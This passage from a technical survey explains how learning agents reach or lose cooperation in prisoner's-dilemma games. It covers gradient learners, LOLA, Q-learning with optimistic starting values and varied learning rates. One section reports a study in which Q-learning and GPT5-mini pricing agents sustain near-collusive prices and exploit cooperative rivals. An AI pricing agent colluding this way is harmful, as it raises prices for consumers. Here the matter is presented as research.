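With smaller steps, the pair reaches the threshold more gradually. As long as the players keep making mistakes, their forgiveness slowly increases until r equals c/b. At that point they are playing generous tit-for-tat (GTFT), and with b = 1 and c = 0.5 they forgive half of all defections. Every strategy earns the same against such a partner, so neither player has a reason to change.

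This resting point is easily disturbed. Wolfe and Plotkin proved that learners who all share one strategy and one step size can never return to GTFT once r falls below c/b. The proof requires a step size of no more than 0.25 at these payoffs. In a simulation with 250 identical learners, adding one part in a million to everyone's forgiveness prevented a return. Populations whose members learn at different speeds can recover from such disturbances.

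### Starting near a fair policy when players can predict each other

Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, tested whether naive learners, which learn independently by following their own gradient, would keep a conditional policy if they started with one. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma once per learning step, with payoffs of 40, 30, 10 and 0, and each could predict how the other would play against it. The other player's move could itself depend on a prediction, so to prevent an infinite regress, each agent had to act without predicting at least one time in 1,000.

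Four probabilities describe an agent's policy: how often it acts on a prediction, how often it cooperates without one, how often it cooperates after predicting cooperation, and how often it cooperates after predicting defection. An agent with the fair policy nearly always acts on a prediction, copying the move it predicts, and cooperates when it doesn't use one. This policy is roughly the one-shot equivalent of tit-for-tat.

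The algebra is the same as in the repeated game, except that predicted moves replace past ones. These payoffs correspond to b = 30 and c = 10, so cooperating gives a higher payoff than defecting if the partner's r is above one third. When Hutter set all the probabilities near one half, r was close to zero, and naive learners ended up always defecting.

In the other experiment, both agents started near the fair policy. They acted on a prediction about 95% of the time. They cooperated about 95% of the time when they made no prediction or predicted cooperation, and about 5% of the time when they predicted defection. This gives an r of about 0.86, well above the threshold, and an initial cooperation rate of about two thirds.

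Hutter ran 100 pairs for 1,000 learning steps. Pairs of naive learners cooperated at a high rate at first, but their cooperation began to break down after a few hundred steps. Pairs that used LOLA, a rule that accounts for how an agent's update will change its partner's next update, cooperated throughout.

Hutter traces the breakdown to the same kind of softening. If the partner is almost fair but occasionally acts at random, unconditional cooperation earns more than the fair policy because it never provokes retaliation. The naive learners therefore relied on predictions less and less. This weakened each agent's reason to reward predicted cooperation, so they did that less often too. The LOLA learners kept using predictions nearly all the time. They also became more forgiving than the fair policy, but not so forgiving that a partner could gain by defecting.

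The starting policy gave the naive learners a few hundred steps of cooperation that they would not have reached from a neutral start, but the cooperation did not last. The experiment covers only one set of payoffs and one large learning rate, and smaller steps might have preserved cooperation for longer. The original LOLA paper, *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), reports a similar split in the repeated game, where naive learners defect in every situation and LOLA learners mostly arrive at TFT.

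Naive learners do better in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), where agents have much less information about each other. Before playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each agent receives a single, usually noisy, number that measures how different their policies are. In the simplest version, an agent cooperates if the number is no higher than a threshold it has chosen.

Suppose the noise is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1 and both agents choose a threshold of 1, so both always cooperate. If one agent lowers its threshold by 0.1, it cooperates 20% less often. The policies are now 0.1 apart, so its partner cooperates 10% less often. The partner's reduction is half the agent's, which corresponds to r = 0.5. With b = 3 and c = 1, the agent saves 0.2 but loses 0.3, so lowering its threshold leaves it worse off. A policy that cooperates regardless of the partner's policy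 cannot support cooperation in this way, because the partner loses nothing by cooperating less.

The same paper trained neural networks in a more complex version of this game. When two networks started from random policies and took turns adapting to each other, they generally ended in mutual defection. In another experiment, the networks first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and to defect against randomly generated policies. When they then adapted to each other, they settled on partial cooperation. The networks adapted to each other by the same self-interested method in both cases, so the difference comes from the starting policies.

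### Which starting policy a self-interested designer would choose

In these experiments, researchers gave both agents the same kind of start. A company deploying an agent controls only its own agent's start, and it may prefer one that lets the agent exploit cooperative rivals. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) examines this choice for pricing software. Here cooperation means collusion, in which two competing firms both keep prices high.

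Luo and colleagues first trained 500 pairs of Q-learners, which gave them 1,000 policies. They scored each policy against its training partner and against an opponent that plays the best response to it. From the scores they picked out three groups:

- Competitive policies earned little with their training partners but were fairly hard to exploit.
- Naively cooperative policies earned a lot with their training partners and did badly against a best-responding opponent.
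- Robustly cooperative policies earned a lot against both.

In a small prisoner's dilemma example, Luo and colleagues class ALLC and Pavlov as naive because a defector can exploit either. They class TFT as robust because the best reply to it is to cooperate. So the naive group in the pricing game includes more than unconditional cooperators.

A firm's strategy combined one of these starting policies, or a random one, with a learning rate of 0.5, 0.05 or 0.005. Luo and colleagues dropped combinations that did poorly in early tests and kept ten strategies. They then paired policies that had not trained together, and each pair played for 10,000 rounds, or about three months if firms change prices every 15 minutes. They set the starting Q-values optimistically, scaling them so that the highest equalled the long-run value of full collusion.

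The table shows the average profit per round that each row's strategy earns against each column's strategy when both firms have costs of 1. Each firm would earn 0.22 under ordinary competition and 0.34 if they colluded perfectly.

| Own strategy | Against random, fast | Against competitive, slow | Against naive, fast | Against naive, slow | Against robust, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, fast (0.5) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
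| Competitive, slow (0.005) | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Naive, fast (0.5) | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Naive, slow (0.005) | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Robust, slow (0.005) | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Cooperation learned with one partner may depend on behavior that a new partner doesn't share. Two slow-learning naive policies earn only 0.24 against each other, although each had colluded well with its own training partner. When Luo and colleagues paired independently trained policies and switched off learning, most pairs earned less than they would have under ordinary competition. Pairs that had trained together could exceed 80% of the gain from perfect collusion with little or no further learning.

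Two slow-learning robust policies also earn only 0.24 against each other. But a robust start loses little to other strategies and does well against a fast-learning naive one, earning 0.28 while its opponent earns 0.24.

Luo and colleagues then treated the choice of strategy as a game between the two firms. It is an equilibrium for both firms to choose the fast-learning naive strategy, and such pairs reach about 70% of the gain from perfect collusion. Their average profit of 0.28 corresponds to only 50% of that gain, presumably because it includes the early rounds. The equilibrium depends on small differences in profit, since five of the ten strategies earn 0.28, to two decimals, against the fast-learning naive one.

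In another equilibrium, each firm chooses at random among several strategies. The next table shows the total probability of each kind of starting policy, in this setting and in others. None of these equilibria includes the random start.

| Setting | Competitive | Naive | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both costs 1, 10,000 rounds | 0% | 49% | 51% |
| Both costs 1, 3,000 rounds | 17% | 0% | 83% |
| Both costs 0.8, 10,000 rounds | 23% | 25% | 53% |
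| Costs 1 and 0.8, high-cost firm | 0% | 24% | 76% |
| Costs 1 and 0.8, low-cost firm | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Both costs 1, less optimistic Q-values | 19% | 34% | 47% |
| Both costs 1, pessimistic Q-values | 0% | 0% | 100% |

How fast a naive policy should learn depends on the setting. In the first row, the fast learner accounts for all of the naive share. When costs differ, the slowest learner accounts for all of the high-cost firm's naive share, and the fast one would be that firm's worst choice against its rival's equilibrium strategy. When both costs are 1 and games last 3,000 rounds, naive policies drop out of the equilibrium because they have less time to recover from being exploited. They also drop out when the menu contains only naive and robust policies with learning rates from 0.3 to 0.7, although a firm that chose a naive one would lose little.

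Learning generally made naive policies harder to exploit. It made robust policies easier to exploit, and more so at high learning rates, much as Hutter's fair agents lost their conditionality. This helps explain why robust policies tended to do better with low learning rates than with high ones.

Robust starting policies do not guarantee cooperation either. When one firm has lower costs, it gains more by undercutting its rival and always chooses a competitive policy. The high-cost firm mostly protects itself with a robust policy, and collusion largely disappears. An earlier study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that firms still earned 75.9% of the gain from full collusion when one firm's costs were twice the other's, but both firms used the same algorithm with the same settings. Luo and colleagues let each firm choose its own policy and assume that each knows its rival's costs.

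The training algorithm also affects how safe a cooperative start is. Luo and colleagues repeated the study with agents that add a bonus to the estimated profit of prices they have rarely tried, then choose the price with the highest total. These agents colluded more than the Q-learners did, but a best-responding opponent could often exploit them. When the menu also included a Q-learner with a random start, that learner became part of the equilibrium, although it had been a poor choice among pretrained Q-learners.

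In the experiments with agents built on the language model GPT5-mini, a record of earlier play replaced pretraining. These games lasted 50 rounds and had only four price levels. Agents with no record and no strategic advice set the competitive price unless the game opened with high prices. Two of the six strategies tested were equilibria when both firms chose them. One gave the agent a record of play against TFT and a prompt that suggested predicting the opponent and responding to it. The other gave the agent a record of play against a robust Q-learning policy and no strategic advice. Both kinds of agent earned close to the profits of perfect collusion, against their own kind and against each other. Against some opponents, agents with the TFT record could also restore high prices after a long spell of competition by repeatedly setting them until the opponent followed.

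## Gradient learners in a population that is mostly defecting

Gradient learning cannot start cooperation in a population where every agent is exactly ALLD. An agent that cooperated a little more would lose c each time and gain nothing, because its partners defect whatever it does. Its forgiveness, q, is already zero and cannot fall further. Its response to cooperation, p, does not affect its payoff, because its partners never cooperate.

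Occasional mistakes don't help cooperation arise. Suppose every probability must lie between ε and 1 − ε, where ε is a small error rate. Wolfe and Plotkin show that against a population of defectors, the slope is −cε for p and −c(1 − ε) for q. Both slopes are negative whatever the learner's strategy or learning rate.

### Which defecting populations are stuck

Strategies other than ALLD can also trap a population. LaPorte and Nowak explain in *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* (2023) that if everyone shares one strategy and follows the payoff gradient, the degree of reciprocity r never crosses c/b. Below that threshold, p and q both fall until q, the level of forgiveness, reaches 0. The population can therefore come to rest at any strategy with q = 0 and p no higher than c/b.

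With b = 1, c = 0.5 and no errors, suppose everyone in one population starts at p = 0.4 and q = 0, and everyone in another starts at p = 0.9 and q = 0. In long games both populations end up defecting in every round, because nobody restarts cooperation once it lapses, so an observer who saw only their moves could not tell them apart before learning starts. The population at 0.4 stays there. In the population at 0.9, an agent that forgives a little gets back nine tenths of its extra cooperation, so forgiveness rises. With small steps, everyone reaches p = 1 and q = 0.1, and cooperation is complete.

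Real populations are rarely uniform, and a few reciprocators may be enough to change the outcome for the rest.

### Fixed pairs and changing partners

McAvoy and colleagues simulated 1,000 gradient learners playing a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, in games that lasted 10,000 rounds on average. Each agent had one probability of cooperating in the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The starting probabilities were drawn from an arcsine distribution, which favors values near 0 and 1, and every agent had a learning rate of 0.001. In one version, agents learned in 500 fixed pairs, and in the other, each agent got a new random partner before every update.

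Most of the fixed pairs ended up defecting. Over 100 runs, their average payoff settled slightly above 1, because a few pairs ended up cooperating. With changing partners, the average payoff also fell at first, but then climbed unevenly to 3, the payoff for full cooperation.

To find out why, McAvoy and colleagues followed an infinitely large population of agents that respond only to the other player's last move. After 400 updates, most agents were near ALLD, but some remained near TFT. By 3,000 updates, agents were moving away from defection, and by 10,000, most reciprocated cooperation and forgave some defections.

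The agents near TFT stay there as cooperation falls because p hardly changes when nearly everyone defects. They are present from the beginning, but at first most of their partners don't reward cooperation, and the average learner becomes less cooperative. Once most agents defect, those near TFT gain by becoming more cooperative and more forgiving towards each other. Defectors who meet them then have a reason to cooperate too.

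Very few agents need to start near TFT. Under the arcsine distribution, only about two agents in 1,000 begin within 0.1 of TFT in all four of their responses to the previous round. If each starting probability is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the figure is one in 10,000. Populations with uniform starts still came close to full cooperation, but took about a million updates instead of 100,000. Strategies further from TFT can also reward cooperation, which may be why the recovery didn't depend on a close match.

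McAvoy and colleagues also divided the 1,000 agents into separate groups and changed partners only within each group. Small groups did not always reach cooperation, and no simple minimum size guaranteed it. The recovery doesn't depend on exact gradients. When agents tried a random nearby strategy and kept it if it earned more against their current partner, most populations still did well, although some fell short of the maximum.

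Changing partners does not solve every social dilemma. With payoffs of T = 5, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 0, learners did not efficiently reach the best average payoff, whether they stayed in fixed pairs or changed partners. In this game, mutual cooperation earns each player only 1 more than mutual defection, while a player who cooperates with a defector earns 3 less than by defecting.

### How forgiveness collapses

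Wolfe and Plotkin removed the randomness of who meets whom. In each update, every agent plays everyone in the population, including itself, and then all agents simultaneously adjust in the direction that raises their average payoff. The 2,500 agents start with p and q spread evenly between 0.001 and 0.999, and the game uses b = 1 and c = 0.5. Either every agent has a learning rate of 0.2, or each has its own fixed rate between 0.01 and 0.39.

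The population ends at ALLD when learning rates are equal, but close to generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) when they vary, even though the average learning rate is the same in both cases and no agent's objective includes anyone else's payoff.

Both populations become less cooperative at first. Against the starting mix, the slopes for p and q are negative for every strategy, so even the agents that later support cooperation lose some of their reciprocity. The loss is larger at higher learning rates. For an agent that starts at TFT, the slope for p is about −0.16, so its first update lowers p by 0.06 at a learning rate of 0.39, by 0.03 at 0.2, and by less than 0.002 at 0.01.

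The direction of learning changes as defectors accumulate. In a population of only ALLD, forgiveness (q) falls 999 times as fast as p. An agent with a learning rate of 0.01 then needs about 100 updates to go from q = 0.5 to the minimum, while its p falls by only 0.0005. Fast learners lose most of their forgiveness early, when p is also falling, but slow learners lose most of theirs later, when p barely changes, so those that started with a high p keep it.

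### The unforgiving state

Eventually every agent's forgiveness reaches the minimum of 0.001, and for a while only p changes. Wolfe and Plotkin call this the transient unforgiving state. It is the closest their model comes to a population that starts out mostly defecting. What happens next depends largely on the agents' values of p at this point.

The population with equal rates enters this state with a higher average p than the varied population, but a lower maximum. The varied population has more agents at ALLD and more with a very high p. The average is therefore a poor guide to which population will recover.

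Wolfe and Plotkin checked that variation in learning rates matters mainly before this point. The varied population still reached GTFT when they switched it to equal, sufficiently low rates at this point, and the other population still ended at ALLD when they switched it to varied rates. Varied learning rates can preserve reciprocity but can't create it, so they wouldn't help a population that starts with every agent at ALLD.

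### Theorem 1

Wolfe and Plotkin's first theorem gives one condition that guarantees defection and another that leads to TFT. It applies when every agent has q = ε, which makes an agent's degree of reciprocity s = p − ε. Each agent contributes the following amount to the pressure on a defector's p:

φ(s) = (bs − c)(s + 1)

The factor bs − c is the return on an extra unit of cooperation with that agent. The factor s + 1 reflects how often the agent cooperates with a defector. It does so at rate ε by mistake, and at a further rate sε in response to the defector's own mistakes.

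Let P be the population average of the positive contributions, counting the others as zero, and let Q be the same average for the negative contributions, with the sign reversed. A defector's p rises if P is greater than Q. The condition for defection uses a third quantity, U, which is calculated like P − Q except that each positive contribution is first divided by (1 − Ls)², where L = 1 − 2ε. This gives each reciprocator the largest effect it could have on any agent. The theorem states:

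- If U < 0, the population converges to ALLD in a finite number of updates.
- If P > Q and every agent's forgiveness stays fixed at ε, the population converges to TFT in a finite number of updates.

Both parts hold for any mix of learning rates and any step size. The proof for TFT uses the fact that if p rises for an agent at ALLD, it rises at least as steeply for every more reciprocal agent. All agents therefore become more reciprocal or stay at the maximum. This cannot reduce P − Q, so the condition still holds at the next update. The proof for ALLD shows that if U is negative, every agent's p falls and U cannot rise.

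The restriction on forgiveness matters only for the TFT part. An agent whose p is falling also has a reason to forgive less, so a population heading for ALLD stays unforgiving even without the restriction. A population heading for TFT would not, because once every agent's degree of reciprocity is above c/b, all of them gain by forgiving more. Wolfe and Plotkin expect such populations to reach GTFT instead, but have not proved it.

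### An example with one third reciprocators

Suppose a share f of the population is fully reciprocal and everyone else is ALLD, with b = 1, c = 0.5 and negligible errors. A reciprocator has s = 1 and contributes (1 − 0.5)(1 + 1) = 1. A defector has s = 0 and contributes −0.5. The condition P > Q becomes

f > 0.5(1 − f)

which means f must exceed one third. For other payoffs, the threshold is c/(2b − c). It falls to one fifth when b is three times c, and rises to one half when b is only 1.5 times c.

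A population at the one-third threshold still has an overall cooperation rate of only about 6%. Pairs of TFT players make up one ninth of all pairings, and when these players make rare mistakes, they cooperate in half of their rounds. Almost everyone in the other pairings defects.

One third is a much larger share than TFT needs under imitation, where x* approaches zero in very long games. TFT spreads by imitation as long as its players earn more than the defectors. A gradient learner, whatever others earn, becomes more reciprocal only if a slight increase in its own p would raise its payoff. Reciprocators affect that calculation only weakly because there is so little cooperation to respond to.

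The reciprocators don't have to be at exactly p = 1. If the population's values of s are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average contribution is 1/12, which is enough for TFT. But a population with 35% at ALLD and the rest spread evenly up to about p = 0.72 meets the condition for defection.

### What the theorem leaves undecided

Many populations meet neither condition. In the example with fully reciprocal agents and defectors, an error rate of 0.001 makes U negative only if fewer than about one agent in 125,000 is reciprocal, so the theorem doesn't determine the outcome for shares between that figure and one third. In a population of 2,500, even one fully reciprocal agent removes the guarantee of defection without guaranteeing cooperation.

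The gap is so wide because reciprocators affect each other far more than they affect defectors. When two TFT agents meet, the slope for p is more than 60,000 times as steep as when a defector meets a TFT agent. A small group of reciprocators can therefore hold its position while barely influencing the majority.

Neither of Wolfe and Plotkin's main simulations met either condition when it entered the unforgiving state. By update 1,900, the population with equal rates had a negative U, which guaranteed defection. The varied population moved towards TFT and began to forgive before P exceeded Q, so the theorem never predicted its recovery.

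Forgiveness probably explains why it recovered early. If reciprocators forgive 2% of defections instead of 0.1%, defectors see about ten times as much cooperation from them. A defector's p would then start rising once reciprocators made up about 5% of the population. But reciprocators this rare would soon forgive less, because most of their partners would still be defectors. So one third is enough when nobody forgives, and a smaller share can be enough when some agents do.

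### The move to generous tit-for-tat

In the varied population, the agents at TFT change first, and some of them are already forgiving defections before any agent has left ALLD. As they become more forgiving, the other agents' gradients turn towards cooperation, and faster learners start moving before slower ones. Fast learners move fairly directly towards GTFT, while slow learners take a longer route and tend to end up more forgiving.

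By update 5,800, every agent had reached the maximum p of 0.999. Their forgiveness averaged 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.13. GTFT has a forgiveness of 0.499 at these payoffs. Wolfe and Plotkin proved that GTFT is the only point at which a population with maximum p has no incentive to change its forgiveness.

The last stage is slow. As average forgiveness approaches one half, a few very forgiving agents can defect more without much retaliation, so they lower their p. The rest of the population then forgives slightly less, which makes exploitation less profitable, and nearly all of these agents raise p again. When the main simulation ended after 25,000 updates, one agent still had a p of only 0.68.

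To estimate what would happen later, Wolfe and Plotkin took a weighted sample of 125 agents, including the stray agent, multiplied their learning rates by 100 and ran ten billion more updates. The stray agent's p returned to almost 0.999, and the whole sample moved close to GTFT without quite reaching it. Two GTFT players earn 0.499 each per round, compared with 0.4995 for two unconditional cooperators and 0.0005 for two defectors, so the population loses almost no payoff by cooperating conditionally rather than unconditionally.

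### Recovery from disturbances

Identical learners can't return to GTFT once a disturbance lowers their degree of reciprocity below c/b. Varied learners can, because their first update after the disturbance separates them, and the slow ones keep a high p while p falls in the others.

Wolfe and Plotkin tested this in 500 runs with equal rates and 500 with varied rates, using 250 agents in each run. They moved a random fraction of the population, from 1% to 100%, away from GTFT, shifting each affected agent in its own random direction by up to 0.01. Every agent returned to the maximum p in all the runs with varied rates, while none did in any run with equal rates.

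The result is clear, but the disturbances were small. Wolfe and Plotkin did not test what happens when a large group of defectors joins or when the slow learners leave. Losing the slow learners could be especially damaging, since the others need their reciprocity to recover.

### Payoffs, population size and noise

Varied learning rates lead to cooperation only at some ratios of benefit to cost (b/c). Wolfe and Plotkin repeated the simulation with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, running 25 populations for each combination of b/c and spread of learning rates. The spread ranged from populations where every agent learned at the same rate to populations split between very slow and very fast learners.

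Cooperation was more common at higher b/c ratios. At some low ratios, no amount of variation in learning rates produced cooperation, while at some intermediate ratios, populations cooperated only if their learning rates varied enough. The main comparison, at b/c = 2, is therefore one case in which variation changes the outcome, and learners with equal rates may not defect at higher ratios.

Nearly all populations of 1,000 agents ended the same way at a given setting, but populations of ten often ended differently, some in cooperation and others in defection. A small population may by chance begin with unusually many or few reciprocators, and these differences average out in a large one.

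Populations may recover more often than the simulations suggest. Wolfe and Plotkin counted a population as defecting once its share of ALLD agents passed a cut-off, which is two thirds when b/c = 2. Beyond this cut-off, P cannot exceed Q even if all the other agents are fully reciprocal. But the theorem does not rule out recovery beyond the cut-off, since the reciprocators may start to forgive.

Random changes in strategy can replace variation in learning rates. When Wolfe and Plotkin added noise to every update, a population with equal learning rates also ended near GTFT. This happened with noise standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.05, although the agents' strategies stayed more spread out at 0.05.

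The size of the slopes may explain why noise works. Among defectors, an agent with a learning rate of 0.2 lowers its p by only about 0.0001 per update, so noise of 0.01 can move p across most of its range. The slope for forgiveness is about 1,000 times as steep, which keeps q near zero. A population with p spread evenly and no forgiveness meets the theorem's condition for TFT. Unlike variation in learning rates, noise can create new reciprocity, so it might also lead a population out of defection when every agent starts at ALLD.

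Wolfe and Plotkin contrast this result with their isolated pairs, which also learned with noise and nearly all defected. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the pairs had noise of only 0.001. Noise of that size would typically have shifted p by less than 0.04 by the time nearly all the pairs were defecting. Pairs with more noise or more time might also escape defection.

### Why the two models disagree about equal learning rates

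Agents that all learned at the same rate reached cooperation in McAvoy and colleagues' model but ended in defection in Wolfe and Plotkin's. The models differ in several ways.

| | McAvoy and colleagues | Wolfe and Plotkin |
|---|---|---|
| Each update uses | one random partner | the average over everyone |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Payoffs | 5, 3, 1, 0 | b = 1, c = 0.5 |
| Strategies respond to | both players' last moves | the other player's last move |
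| Starting probabilities | mostly near 0 or 1 | evenly spread |
| Minimum error rate | none | 0.001 |
| Outcome with equal rates | cooperation | defection |

The most important difference is probably how agents combine what they learn from different partners. Suppose one agent in ten is fully reciprocal and the rest are ALLD, with b = 1 and c = 0.5. A defector's slope for forgiveness is +0.5 with a reciprocal partner and −0.5 with another defector. A defector that averages over all partners gets a slope of 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.4, so its forgiveness stays at the minimum.

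A learner that meets one partner at a time behaves differently when its forgiveness is at the minimum. Meeting a defector changes nothing, because its forgiveness can't fall any further, but meeting a reciprocator raises it, so the average change is 0.1 × 0.5 = +0.05. The next defector it meets will cancel the increase, so the learner gains only a little forgiveness, and only briefly.

Reciprocators gain more from meeting partners one at a time. At an error rate of 0.001, the upward pull on forgiveness when two tit-for-tat (TFT) players meet outweighs the downward pull from more than 100 meetings with defectors. A TFT player that averages over the whole population can become more forgiving only if reciprocators make up more than about 0.8% of it, while one that meets partners one at a time can do so whenever it meets another reciprocator, however rare they are.

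Like noise, chance meetings make agents with the same strategy and learning rate diverge. But chance can't fully explain the recovery, because McAvoy and colleagues' population also recovered when it was infinitely large, where random differences between encounters average out. In Wolfe and Plotkin's infinitely large population, equal learners still ended in defection.

The starting strategies may matter too. If agents respond only to the other player's last move, about 4% of them begin within 0.1 of TFT under the arcsine distribution, compared with 1% when probabilities are evenly spread. Neither paper changes only the way agents meet, so how much each difference contributes is uncertain. Wolfe and Plotkin leave open what would happen if their agents estimated the gradient from a sample of partners.

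Averaging over everyone hinders cooperation under some learning rules but not others. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe, 2024) studied agents that copy others who earn more. At b/c = 10, these agents cooperated 98% of the time when they compared average payoffs across all their games, but 51% of the time when they compared only the payoff from the last round of their last game. A defector that has just exploited someone looks successful if others see only its latest payoff, so a single encounter can mislead imitators. A gradient learner doesn't copy its partner, and a single encounter with a reciprocator can make it more cooperative.

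Random partners have also helped gradient learners in other settings. In *Population-based learning in simple stochastic games*, Merrill and McAvoy (2025) found that random partners reversed defection among self-interested learners in several games, including some where the players' moves change the situation they face next. Earlier studies of Q-learners had found that random partners lead to widespread defection. Merrill and McAvoy suggest that this defection may be due to the Q-learning rule itself, the use of one-shot games, or stopping training too early.

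## Q-learning: how starting expectations decide whether defection lasts

A gradient learner has no incentive to stop defecting when every partner plays ALLD. A Q-learner sometimes switches to cooperating anyway, because it chooses the move with the higher Q-value, and its Q-value for cooperating may be too high. Two pairs of Q-learners that start out defecting in every situation can therefore end up behaving differently because their initial Q-values differ.

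### From always-defect to Pavlov

Bertrand and colleagues proved that two Q-learners with a one-round memory can go from ALLD to lasting cooperation if they start with optimistic Q-values, meaning values above what the agents at first earn. Without exploration, the learners go through three stages:

1. Both defect every round. The payoffs are lower than they expected, so their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls. Their estimate for cooperating there stays the same, because neither has tried it. Once defection has the lower estimate, both cooperate.
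2. Both still prefer to defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Bertrand and colleagues call this policy lose-shift. It lowers the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation until cooperating looks better there too.
3. Both now cooperate after mutual cooperation and after mutual defection, which makes them Pavlov players. Each further round of cooperation raises their estimate for cooperating, so they continue.

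The proof requires three conditions on the starting values. In the table, Q(DD, C) is the value of cooperating after mutual defection, Q(CC, C) the value after mutual cooperation, and so on. The last column uses T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and δ = 0.8. Pavlov would not be an equilibrium with T = 5.

| Purpose | Condition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving ALLD | Q(DD, C) > P/(1 − δ) | Q(DD, C) above 5 |
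| Moving from lose-shift to Pavlov | Q(DD, C) < (P + δR)/(1 − δ²) < Q(CC, C), and Q(DD, D) < Q(CC, C) | Q(DD, C) below 9.44, Q(CC, C) above 9.44 and above Q(DD, D) |
| Staying with Pavlov | Q(CC, C) < R/(1 − δ) | Q(CC, C) below 15 |

Permanent mutual defection is worth 5, and permanent mutual cooperation is worth 15. Alternating between the two, starting with a round of mutual defection, is worth 9.44. The value of cooperating must therefore start between 5 and 9.44 after mutual defection, and between 9.44 and 15 after mutual cooperation.

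### One start that succeeds and two that fail

Suppose both learners value cooperation at 7 after mutual defection and at 12 after mutual cooperation. They value defection slightly more, at 8 and 13, so they begin as ALLD. The learning rate is 0.1, and neither learner explores.

| After round | Both players' move | Q(DD, D) | Q(DD, C) | Q(CC, D) | Q(CC, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 8 | 7 | 13 | 12 |
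| 21 | D | 6.96 | 7 | 13 | 12 |
| 22 | C | 6.96 | 7.64 | 13 | 12 |
| 23 | D | 6.96 | 7.64 | 12.41 | 12 |
| 24 | C | 6.96 | 8.17 | 12.41 | 12 |
| 25 | D | 6.96 | 8.17 | 11.92 | 12 |
| 26 | C | 6.96 | 8.61 | 11.92 | 12 |
| 27 | C | 6.96 | 8.61 | 11.92 | 12.06 |

The estimate for defecting after mutual defection moves 2% of the way towards 5 each round and drops below 7 after 21 rounds. Two rounds of defection after mutual cooperation then bring Q(CC, D) below 12. From round 26 the pair cooperates every round, and Q(CC, C) climbs towards 15.

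If Q(DD, C) starts at 4 instead of 7, the pair never cooperates. The estimate for defection approaches 5 from above, so it never falls below 4. Both learners underestimate the value of cooperation, and they never correct that estimate because they never cooperate.

If Q(DD, C) starts at 7 but Q(CC, C) starts at 9 instead of 12, the pair still leaves ALLD after 21 rounds, but it switches to lose-shift and stays there. Each player's estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 13 towards 9.44, so it always exceeds the estimate of 9 for cooperating. The players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection forever, earning an average of 2 a round.

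The conditions guarantee success, but some starts that violate them also succeed. The start with Q(CC, C) at 9 does lead to Pavlov if Q(CC, D) begins at 10 instead of 13. Q(DD, C) is still low when the pair begins to alternate, which temporarily pulls Q(CC, D) below 9.44. After five rounds in which the pair defects following mutual cooperation, Q(CC, D) has dropped to 8.94, and the pair cooperates from then on.

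### Exploration and neural networks

An agent that sometimes makes a random move can disrupt this sequence. One update can change an estimate by at most (T − S)α/(1 − δ), where α is the learning rate. In the example, this limit is 2, enough to erase the difference between a starting value of 7 and defection's value of 5. With a learning rate of 0.01, the maximum change is 0.2.

Bertrand and colleagues show that with a small enough learning rate α and little enough exploration, the pair very probably reaches a cooperative policy. The number of rounds required is proportional to 1/α, so lowering the learning rate to make this outcome more likely also delays it. In their theorem, they count lose-shift as cooperative as well as Pavlov, although a lose-shift pair defects half the time.

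They also simulated the process with payoffs of 3.8, 3.6, 2 and 1.8 and δ = 0.6, running 100 pairs for 2,000 rounds at each combination of learning rate and exploration rate. Cooperation was more common when both rates were low. No pair cooperated at an exploration rate of 0.2, where Pavlov is no longer stable.

In deep Q-learning, a neural network estimates the Q-values, so a designer cannot write starting values into a table. Bertrand and colleagues instead set them by training the network against an opponent that moved at random. Defecting is the best reply to such an opponent, so the network learned ALLD. It also learned to expect a higher payoff from defecting than it would get against another defector, because the random opponent cooperated half the time.

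With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.8, this training would set every value for defecting at 12.5 and every value for cooperating at 11.5. These values break the second condition because Q(DD, C) is above 9.44 and Q(DD, D) is above Q(CC, C). Two learners that start with these values and have a learning rate of 0.1 would still reach Pavlov if they did not explore.

After this training, the network played against itself while its exploration rate fell from 0.5 to 0.01. In five runs it went from ALLD to Pavlov, though by a different route. It first learned to cooperate after rounds where it had cooperated and the other player had defected, then after mutual defection and mutual cooperation. It didn't learn to defect again after being exploited until about 6,000 training steps had passed. These runs show that neural networks can escape defection too, but five runs with one set of payoffs are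 little evidence of how often they do.

### What happens when the players do not share a table

The main limit of the proof is that both players use the same Q-table. Two separate tables would give the same result if they started out identical and the players never explored, because both players would then make the same moves and the same updates. Sharing a table matters when separate tables would differ or when the players would explore at different times.

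Suppose one learner has the successful table from the example, and its partner's table differs only in valuing defection after mutual defection at 9 instead of 8. Both value defection at 8 after rounds in which their moves differed. The first learner tries cooperating in round 22, but its partner, which would have needed 35 rounds of mutual defection to do the same, still defects. The failed attempt lowers the first learner's estimate for cooperating from 7 to 6.94, just below its estimate for defecting, and raises the partner's estimate for defecting from 7.62 to 7.90.

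The agents may still cooperate later, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Bertrand and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Barfuss and Meylahn, *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, in which separate learners move between several strategies but mostly play Pavlov.

### Judging payoffs against an aspiration

Disappointment can end defection in older models that don't use Q-values. In the model from Michael Macy and Andreas Flache's *Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (2002), each player has a probability of cooperating and an aspiration level, the payoff it considers satisfactory. The player becomes more likely to repeat its last move if the payoff was above this level, and less likely if it was below.

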